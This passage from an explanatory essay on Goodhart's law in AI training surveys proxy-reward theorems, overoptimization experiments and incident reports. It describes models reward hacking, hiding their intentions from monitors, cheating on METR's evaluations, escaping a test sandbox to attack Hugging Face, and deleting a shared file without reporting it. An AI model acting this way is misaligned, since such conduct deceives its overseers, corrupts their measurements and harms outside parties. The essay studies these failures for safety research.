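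Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The contemporary value is the most anyone can expect from a policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. The primordial value is the most anyone can expect from a fully informed agent that maximises a reward function unrelated to the true one. If the same robot were superintelligent and its objective were a random function of its camera images, it might rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highest. Marklund and colleagues think this would be far worse than lying on the floor.

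They then choose a safety threshold between the baselines and call any expected value below it catastrophic. This definition is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word, because the threshold can be as high as the contemporary value. With the threshold set there, a system that left people very slightly worse off would count as a catastrophe.

In one example of a serious failure, a coding agent maintains the software that runs a power grid, and its proxy counts outages and passed safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. An incompetent agent could not have got these changes accepted. This is a version of the delegation claim, and the model makes it as strong as possible by assuming that the agent knows its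 environment perfectly. Anyone who holds the competence claim about the same agent would reject that assumption.

### Working out the bound

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the expected true value is at least the threshold T, the proxy must carry at least

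(1/p) × [T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))] bits.

Here p is the highest attainability of any outcome, and b is a baseline term equal to the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the corresponding reward.

With T at 0.5 and b at 0.01, the expression in square brackets is 2.82 − 0.49, or 2.33. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes.

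Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a simple case. One in a hundred outcomes is safe, with a value of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a value of 0. The outcomes fall into a million groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one of them, but the designer does not know which. Because the agent will choose the reachable outcome with the highest proxy score, the top-scoring outcome in every group needs to have a good chance of being safe. Raising that chance from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits per group. The proxy has to include this information for all million groups, although the agent will use it for only one.

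A message of 0.3 megabytes is about as long as a short novel in plain text. If the designer communicates only by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice provides at most one bit, so the message takes at least 2.3 million choices, which a large AI company could afford. A chance of 50 per cent is a low standard of safety, but requiring 99 per cent raises the minimum only to 6.5 million bits, or 0.8 megabytes. Because these are minimums, a message of that length might not be enough, but under these inputs the theorem gives no reason to think that a safe objective is out of reach.

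The bound is inversely proportional to attainability but depends only logarithmically on the baseline term. With the threshold at 0.5, it changes as follows.

| Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in a million | 21 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes |
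| 0.01 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 290,000 terabytes |

The bound is therefore astronomical only if attainability is tiny or the baseline term is extraordinarily small. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and test logs, and Marklund and colleagues roughly guess that specifying one might take terabytes. Each exact record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the contingency plan would need "perhaps millions or billions" of them. At terabytes per record, the plan would be too long for anyone to send.

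The terabyte figure is the weaker part of this argument. In the paper's own analysis, the expression in brackets reflects how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome. That number depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking one out takes fewer than seven bits, even if each outcome takes a terabyte to describe. It takes a full terabyte only if about one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion is safe.

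Safe outcomes could be that rare, because almost every possible terabyte of data is gibberish and does not describe a working power grid. But a designer can exclude nearly all the gibberish with a short rule, such as requiring the grid's frequency to stay close to 50 hertz. The theorem does not account for such rules, because it assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other.

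### When similar outcomes have similar values

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limitation and prove a second theorem that partly removes it. They divide the outcomes into cells, so that all outcomes in a cell have the same value and the values of different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell. The agent can now generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. If winter and summer blackouts belonged to different cells, the agent could learn nothing about one from the fact that the other is bad.

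They argue that this is unlikely to make the bound manageable. If the environment involves no chance, and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is exactly as attainable as each of its outcomes, so the bound stays at 2.3 million bits.

Their own coding agent makes the second condition hard to accept. Two futures can be equally good and differ only in the prompts people happen to send. The agent can reach each future only in an environment where people send those prompts, so it can reach one and not the other. Suppose a cell contains ten million such outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then almost always reach at least one, so the cell's attainability is close to 1 and the bound drops to about 2.3 bits. With a thousand outcomes in the largest cell, the bound would be about 2,300 bits. Complete independence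 is as artificial as the assumption it replaces, but the example shows that generalisation could remove almost all of the attainability factor.

Other results on alignment also depend heavily on what the person and the AI system have in common at the start. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how many messages the two need to exchange before they probably agree, to within a small error, on the expected value of some quantity. In Nayebi's protocol, the number grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the task. A task described by only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible states, so agreement could take far too long even between perfectly rational parties. This result does not assume a common prior, meaning the same beliefs before either side receives any evidence. Nayebi cites an earlier result by Scott Aaronson that with a common prior, the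 number of messages does not depend on the number of states. People and AI systems will not have exactly the same prior, but a system trained on human writing starts with something in common with people.

Both of Marklund and colleagues' theorems also assume that the range of outcomes an agent could bring about gives no clue to which of them are good. Doing nothing can still be safe under this assumption, because the link between a policy and its outcome can depend on the true reward. But the assumption rules out learning from the surroundings. For example, an agent that found itself among hospitals and power stations could otherwise reasonably infer that people want health and electricity. Without the assumption, the situation could also be worse than the theorems imply, for instance if good outcomes are systematically harder to reach than bad ones.

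The designer in this model sends a single message before the agent knows anything about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could instead keep correcting the proxy as the agent learns. In the simple case, this would make nearly all of that message unnecessary, because once the agent knows which of the million groups it can reach, the designer needs to send only the 2.33 bits for that group. But the agent has to ask before it acts, and the designer has to recognise a dangerous plan when the agent describes it.

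The theorems show that a designer needs a very long message if values follow no simple pattern and everything must be settled in advance. Marklund and colleagues go further in their abstract, where they write that the results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they note that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system, so the deployed system is not explicitly maximising such an objective. They leave open when a frozen system is safe.

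### Light pressure on a crude proxy

If designers cannot send enough information, they could limit how hard the agent pursues the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove a result about this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts with a random mixture of the policies that are best for someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. It then shifts towards policies with a higher proxy reward, but incurs a penalty, based on KL divergence, for moving away from the starting mixture. The optimisation pressure is set by a number λ (lambda); at zero the agent keeps the starting mixture, and as λ rises the proxy matters more.

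According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can send, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give an expected true value above the contemporary value. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others once the environment and true reward are known.

To prove it, Marklund and colleagues build a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η (eta) and adding independent, normally distributed noise. They can make the proxy carry as little information as they like by shrinking η. They show that as λ starts to rise from zero, the expected true value rises at a rate equal to η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. Neither factor is negative, so a little optimization pressure improves the expected true value.

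The improvement can be very small. If the agent starts with an even choice between policies worth 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With η at 0.1, the expected value initially rises by 0.001 for each unit of λ. The theorem also gives no method for finding a good λ, and its proxy comes from the true reward, which real designers cannot write down. Marklund and colleagues have proved only that some constraint yields an outcome slightly better than the starting point, although they say that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes".

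The noise in this proof is light-tailed and independent of true value, a combination that was harmless in the hiring example. Optimizing such a proxy harder can still end badly here because the starting point is different. The hiring committee compared its winner with a randomly chosen applicant. Marklund and colleagues compare the outcome the agent selects with present arrangements, which they assume are far better than an arbitrary outcome a powerful agent could bring about. A weak proxy can improve a choice between sensible policies and still be a very poor guide for choosing among everything such an agent could do.

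### From an unknown breaking point to a cap

Maier and colleagues also argue for limiting optimisation, but they do not calculate how much information a safe proxy needs. They hold that developers of general-purpose AI cannot write down exactly what they want, because training needs an explicit function, while people's preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many unusual cases undecided. Learning a reward model from human choices does not solve this, because the reward model is also trained and has its own errors.

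They expect the harmful case, in which the proxy's errors have thicker tails than the true values, because the proxy leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained and an error could grow in any of them.

Maier and colleagues add that an agent can pursue almost any goal better by staying in operation, gaining resources and resisting modification, which writers on AI safety therefore call convergent instrumental goals. Training a system not to pursue them adds another objective that developers specify imperfectly and the system learns imperfectly. Maier and colleagues argue that as the system becomes more capable, it will pursue the wrong goal and become harder to correct, until people irreversibly lose control of it. Since nobody can tell beforehand when this will happen, they want developers to stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or to restrict what the model can represent.

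This proposal requires choosing a level for the cap. If, as Maier and colleagues say, no one can locate the breaking point, no one can tell whether a particular cap lies below it, or by what margin. The only cap certain to be low enough would be no optimisation at all, which they do not propose. But if a rough estimate is good enough to set a cap, it could also show that some systems are well short of the breaking point.

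A developer may be able to estimate roughly how much a proxy differs from the true objective without fully describing that objective. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for stopping before the true reward falls. The rule requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treated as directions in the same kind of space that Skalse and colleagues use. An overconfident developer could get that limit wrong, but specifying it takes far less information than specifying the whole true reward function.

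Developers can also watch for the breaking point without predicting it, by increasing the pressure in steps and checking the true objective separately after each one. Chicago's second examination made such a check possible for the schools. The check has to use something the system is not training on, and it has to cover whatever is going wrong. The breaking point can also move further away while the pressure rises, because developers improve the proxy as they go and a more capable system may be better at learning what people want.

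Two parts of the argument are hard to reconcile with the cap. Maier and colleagues point out that even one person rarely has a consistent utility function. If so, there may be no single true objective whose expected value rises and then collapses, in which case "strong Goodhart" cannot be the default. They also object that trained models fall short of their objectives because of limited capacity and incomplete training, yet a cap works by limiting capacity or cutting training short. Both points can hold, since falling short of a bad proxy may be safer than reaching it, but then those shortfalls are not in themselves a reason for alarm.

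The case for capping optimisation is strongest where checks would come too late. Step-by-step testing fails if the true objective collapses suddenly, if the system hides the damage, or if nobody can undo it. Those possibilities come from the argument about instrumental goals, and a proxy can fail without any of them. A writing assistant that learns to flatter its users has gone past its breaking point, but its developers can notice this and retrain it. They may be unable to do the same with an agent that controls a power grid and can block its own replacement. An unknown breaking point therefore justifies a limit on optimisation only if there is also evidence that going past it would be hard to detect or reverse, and that evidence will differ between systems.

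## Training experiments that push a proxy until it fails

A developer rarely knows how close a proxy is to failing, but researchers can design training runs to find out. They train a system on the proxy and use a separate measure, which does not affect training, to stand in for the true objective. Then they increase the optimisation pressure and plot both scores. If the proxy score rises while the separate measure falls, the result supports the delegation claim.

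Chicago's state examination did much the same for the city's high-stakes test, but other things were changing in Chicago's schools at the time. In a training experiment, researchers can start from the same model each time and vary only the pressure or the quality of the proxy, so they can be fairly sure what caused a difference. They also get a dose-response curve, which shows how much pressure the proxy can take before it fails and how steeply the true objective falls after that.

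### A large reward model in place of people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, asking people to judge enough answers at every stage of training would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The gold model picked the better answer from each pair it was given. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of its choices to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the same answers with the gold model.

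They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. For both methods they measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score R followed these curves, where log is the natural logarithm:

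- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The starting model's average gold score is set at zero. α determines how much the gold score rises per unit of d before the decline begins, and β determines how much that gain shrinks as d increases. The values of α and β depend on the method, the proxy's size, and its training data.

With best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the score peaks at 0.9, at a distance of 3, which takes about 22,000 answers per question. Returning to zero would take about 12 quadrillion, so nobody would ever see the score fall that far. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each training step starts from where the last one ended. Its gold score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

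Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This was a harder test than fitting a curve to data they already had. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

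The size of the language model made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same divergence. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable system exploits the same proxy sooner, but two sizes are too few to settle the matter. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy.

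They attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism, because independent, normally distributed noise, as in the hiring example, would not make the gold score fall. Late in training, the answers no longer resemble those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were usually better may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model stopped the model sooner, but at any given divergence the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues therefore compare the penalty to early stopping, though they suspect the result depends on their training settings. Their formula suggests that collecting fresh comparisons would help more. If developers cover the same distance in k equal stages and train a new proxy before each one, the final gold score rises by βd log k. This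 assumes that α and β stay the same throughout, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It measures outcomes by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

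GPT-4 and the gold model are both stand-ins for the true objective. Gao and colleagues point out that people may choose answers that only appear to meet their needs, and that the experiment leaves out this gap between what people choose and what meets their needs. A gold model trained on such choices could keep giving higher scores to answers that had stopped becoming more useful. In that case, the proxy would fail earlier than it appears to on the curve.

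### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues avoided that problem by using artificial worlds small enough for a computer to calculate the true reward exactly. These included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, networks of up to 512 states with random connections, and branching trees. For each world, they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing the other into it in varying proportions.

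In 19.3 per cent of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, enough pressure on the proxy made the true reward fall below an earlier peak. In the rest, maximising the proxy gave at least as much true reward as any lower pressure did. The percentage includes even tiny falls and depends on which worlds and proxies the researchers chose, so it is a poor guide to how often such falls happen elsewhere. The experiments do show that maximising a proxy doesn't always reduce the true reward below an earlier peak, even when the rewards are chosen with no care.

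Their explanation is geometric. Suppose the owner of a courier robot values deliveries and collections equally, but the proxy counts only deliveries. A delivery takes 15 minutes and a collection takes 7.5. The robot starts with one of each per hour and is idle the rest of the time. It first fills its idle time with deliveries, reaching 3.5 an hour and raising the true reward from 2 to 4.5. After that, it can raise the proxy only by replacing its one collection with half a delivery, which lowers the true reward to 4.

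Now suppose that a collection takes twice as long as a delivery and the robot has time for six deliveries an hour. It fills its idle time as before and reaches four deliveries and one collection, for a true reward of 5. Replacing the collection with two more deliveries then raises the true reward to 6. In both cases the robot moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a limit, then moves along that limit. The true reward rises on the straight stretch as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Each limit turns the robot further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as pressure rises.

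The early-stopping rule uses the same picture. A developer estimates the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, and stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy reward vector, which is 1 here. The robot's angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. Swapping a collection for half a delivery raises the proxy by 0.45 per unit of distance, so the developer should stop, while swapping it for two deliveries raises the proxy by 0.89, so the developer should continue. A developer who knew only that the angle was at most 70 degrees would have a threshold of 0.94, and would stop in both cases and lose the last unit of true reward in the second.

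The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. Since most runs would not have fallen anyway, Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If the developer's estimate of the angle is too small, the rule may offer no protection.

### The comparison with overfitting

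A machine-learning model that trains for too long on the same examples can get worse at handling new ones, which is called overfitting. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, argues that overfitting is a well-studied form of Goodhart's law. Performance on the training examples is the proxy, and performance on new examples is the goal. Both improve at first, but then performance on new examples declines while performance on the training examples keeps improving. Researchers usually test the model on examples they have held back from training and stop training when its results on them begin to decline.

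Sohl-Dickstein also points out that more capacity can cure overfitting. He fits curves to ten data points. A curve with four parameters can't pass through them all but stays close. One with ten parameters can pass through every point only by swinging wildly between them, while one with 10,000 passes through them smoothly. Overfitting is worst when the model has just enough capacity to fit its examples.

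This is a reason to doubt that more powerful systems must do worse on a given proxy. But the cure depends on the ten points being correct. If a reward model wrongly favours long answers, a larger language model can learn to write long answers without any wild swings and still learn the wrong thing. Holding back examples has the same weakness, because scoring new questions with the same faulty reward model would not reveal the error.

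### Errors that an automatic checker accepts

For mathematics and programming, developers now often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. A confident tone does not affect its result, but a verifier is still a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that it usually checks only the final result, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning can get the same reward as a sound derivation.

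Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on such a verifier does harm. They assume that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct answer, but also accepts some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 60 to 80 per cent and q from 10 to 40 per cent. Reward rises by a third, but the share of correct answers falls from 54 to 48 per cent. In general, this share falls whenever p times the rate of increase of q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of increase of p.

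Whether q grows depends on two things. The first is how common accepted errors already are, since they contribute to the training signal in proportion to their frequency and so tend to reinforce themselves. The second is what the model learns from its correct answers. Whatever makes a correct answer more likely than a rejected one can also favour accepted errors, which makes q grow faster, or work against them, in which case q can shrink. This effect depends on the model and the task, and it can change during training.

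Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record cannot show whether accepted answers are wrong. The record contains every question, answer, score and update, but it would be identical if all the accepted answers were right. No method that uses only this record is guaranteed to detect accepted wrong answers, or to reduce their number without also losing correct ones. A developer who watches the reward curve therefore has no reliable sign of when to stop. The proof covers every possible division of accepted answers into right and wrong, so it does not rule out a monitor that works well because it uses prior knowledge of what cheating usually looks like.

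One such monitor reads the notes that many models write before they answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes experiments in which OpenAI researchers built this kind of monitor into the reward. The models could learn to write notes that hid their intentions while they continued to cheat. The notes became less useful as evidence once the researchers made them a target, much as Strathern's sentence predicts.

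Moya and colleagues instead propose auditing a sample of accepted answers to establish whether they are correct. They use the results to adjust the training so that accepted errors become rarer and correct answers more common. In their language-model experiment, verifier reward rose while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed the fall. The method works only if the adjustment is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull towards errors. It also assumes that the audits are right, which is reasonable for arithmetic but less so for an essay or a legal opinion.

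### Giving the judge a critic

Where no verifier exists, developers can have one language model judge another's answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether an opponent makes such a judge harder to fool. The researchers used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but used the answers only to measure accuracy. The judge was a weaker model that solved about two thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training.

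In the ordinary version, a model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The reward kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained commentary impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

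Kenton and colleagues took these measurements on problems the model had not trained on. Ordinary overfitting would have made the reward fall on these problems, but it rose on them too. The model had learned a way to persuade this particular judge, so what it learned carried over to new questions.

In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong and receives the share of the votes that the solution does not. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the answer key. It also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

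The comparison is not quite even, however. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate version to keep it stable, and only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. The debate version may therefore have held up longer partly because its training was gentler. But when they weakened the judge, adding a critic helped, and letting the model reply to the critic helped further, which gentler training doesn't explain as easily.

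Debate training also rewarded the critic for exploiting the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to look for faults in everything, because that earned votes. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such limits is likely to produce a hacked judge, and a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues found that critics did exploit the judge.

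Other remedies did worse. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led to faster reward hacking, and a critic that did not train alongside the model did not help. The successful version needed several rounds of adjustment by people who could check the results against an answer key. A developer training a model to summarise long documents would have to make similar adjustments without an answer key.

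### Loopholes in written rules

Regulations, like reward functions, set measurable conditions that capture only part of what their designers want. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules that authorities had amended to close loopholes. They removed the amendments and trained a model to write plans that scored well under the original rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. A second language model translated each plan into actions and calculated the outcome. After every round, the system patched each loophole the model had successfully used, and training continued.

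The removed amendments served as the separate measure. They are a good choice because they show what the authorities objected to after seeing it, and because Liu and colleagues did not write them. The trained model found loopholes corresponding to 61 per cent of the amendments. Three other methods had the same number of attempts but did not change the model.

| Method | Amendments matched by some plan | Plans that matched an amendment |
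|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 90.9% |
| Many plans written in one pass | 53.8% | 84.3% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.8% | 79.3% |

Training gave the best results, but they were only about 7 percentage points better than the unchanged model's results in one pass. The model found most of the loopholes without any training on rewards, just by making many attempts. Its earlier training data may also have described some of them, since Liu and colleagues had collected the cases from news reports, forums and policy documents.

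To see whether the behaviour extends beyond known cases, Liu and colleagues invented 20 environments with planted loopholes and rewrote each as a story set in a fictional world. About a third of the trained model's distinct plans in these environments matched no planted loophole. They count these plans as novel discoveries, and some may be, but others may not match because they exploit nothing. Unmatched plans count as misses in the table above.

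The simulated outcomes seem to reflect the plans fairly reliably. Human reviewers accepted about 90 per cent of the actions the second model extracted, and agreed with 93 of 100 decisions about whether a plan matched an amendment. It is much less certain whether the plans would work on a real regulator. The reward scheme also encouraged escalation, since a plan earned extra reward for beating the best earlier score under the patched rules. The experiment therefore shows that a model can find gaps in regulations when it is rewarded for finding them. A company that trained a model using its profits as the reward could create that incentive unintentionally.

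### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

Several experiments have tested whether learning to exploit one task affects a model's behavior on others. In a controlled study that Anthropic reported in 2024, researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a new task in which it could alter its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a comparison model without that training never did so in 100,000. The behavior was rare, but the comparison links it to the training.

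In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a larger effect when they studied reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack rewards drastically increased the model's deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

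One remedy, "inoculation prompting", is to tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. The model can still exploit it, but other misbehaviour is much less likely to follow. Rewarding the model for hacking therefore cannot fully explain why misbehaviour spreads. It also seems to matter whether the model is disobeying instructions when it hacks. Rogero adds that nobody fully understands why the method works and that later research has found gaps in it.

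Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, tested whether models learn to aim for the grader's approval. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward, then gave it tasks where these conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking and notes that a model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The delegation problem is serious in either case, because better performance on the grader's tests would no longer be evidence that the model does what people ask.

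To study how hacking spreads, researchers need a model that has learned to hack, so they often choose or build tasks that make hacking possible. They can then measure what hacking leads to, but not how often ordinary training produces it. Exploitable tasks also occur outside the laboratory. In an assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. To learn how much ordinary training contributes to hacking, researchers would need to audit a random sample of a developer's real training tasks, including those with no suspected loophole.

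## What AI systems in use do with their objectives

Organisations that test released models sometimes find them cheating on tests meant only to measure their ability.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended mostly on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

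| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

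METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. That suits an employer who would reject such work, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success mixes skill at programming with skill at finding loopholes. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

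Like other reward hacking, this cheating supports the delegation claim and counts against the competence claim. It also made METR's measurement unreliable in the way Strathern described, because a high score no longer showed what the model could do.

Published rates of cheating include only what testers detected. For METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers first checked unusually high scores by hand. When they then read every attempt at the affected tasks, they found far more cheating, because much of it had failed to produce a high score. For tasks with a maximum score, they used a second model to flag suspicious behaviour. Both methods raised many false alarms.

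### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and that reward gaming contributed to the incident.

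METR reported in August, after a separate investigation, that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, not to steal its answer keys. Either would help an agent score without doing the work, but an answer key helps only with the tasks it covers, while knowing how the scorer works could help with any task it marks. If METR is right about the motive, the agents were focused on the proxy itself.

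At least one agent knew that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope. It said so in its reasoning log, then gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it". The first reason suggests that gaming becomes more likely when honest work cannot succeed. Something similar happened at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where a setup error had made one test impossible to solve. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), a model kept trying, ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

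The agents' second reason, that their peers were doing it, has no counterpart in a model of one agent maximising one score. Their reason suggests that testing agents one at a time could miss behaviour that appears when they communicate.

The incident is weak evidence of how often agents do such things, since these agents had reduced safeguards and were taking a hacking test. But it does show that gaming an objective can harm people who had no part in choosing it.

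### Benchmarks as proxies

Benchmark scores are proxies for ability, and people act on them. Buntz (2026) points out in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that companies cite the scores in press releases, investors use them to justify valuations, and engineers use them to choose a model.

Hao Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit the scoring software of eight prominent benchmarks. It scored about 100 per cent on six of them, about 98 per cent on a seventh and 73 per cent on the eighth, without solving a single task. Because they designed the agent to do this, the result shows how much false success is possible on these benchmarks but doesn't measure how much published scores contain.

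Models have also cheated without being built to do so. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, where many of the benchmarks were stored, performance fell by about 15 per cent. As with the supervised retests in Chicago, removing the shortcut gives a rough idea of how much it had added to the score.

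Benchmarks can also reject good work. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can repair faults in real software. OpenAI retired it after an audit found that 59.4 per cent of the problems examined had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems for the audit that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower. On a problem with such tests, a model that remembers the expected repair scores higher than one that works out a different, equally good repair. NIST notes that agents had also been finding later versions of the code in the project's history. A developer who used the score to choose between two models could therefore pick the one that remembered more repairs or looked up more of them.

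### Two tests of cheating

Two groups have tried to directly measure models' tendency to cheat by giving many models the same opportunities. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released CheatBench in September 2026. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December, and its 17 benchmarks include a test of reward hacking.

In CheatBench, Phan and colleagues combine a request for honest work with a planted clue that leads to a shortcut. In one task, an agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from what it shows, but the image file points to another file that contains the coordinates. The agent cheats if it opens that second file, but not if it only notices the pointer. Most of the prompts do not explicitly forbid the shortcut. Phan and colleagues argue that an agent should understand such expectations anyway, just as an interviewer who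 asks for a writing sample need not list every form of plagiarism.

Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Faisal describes the test as covering tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

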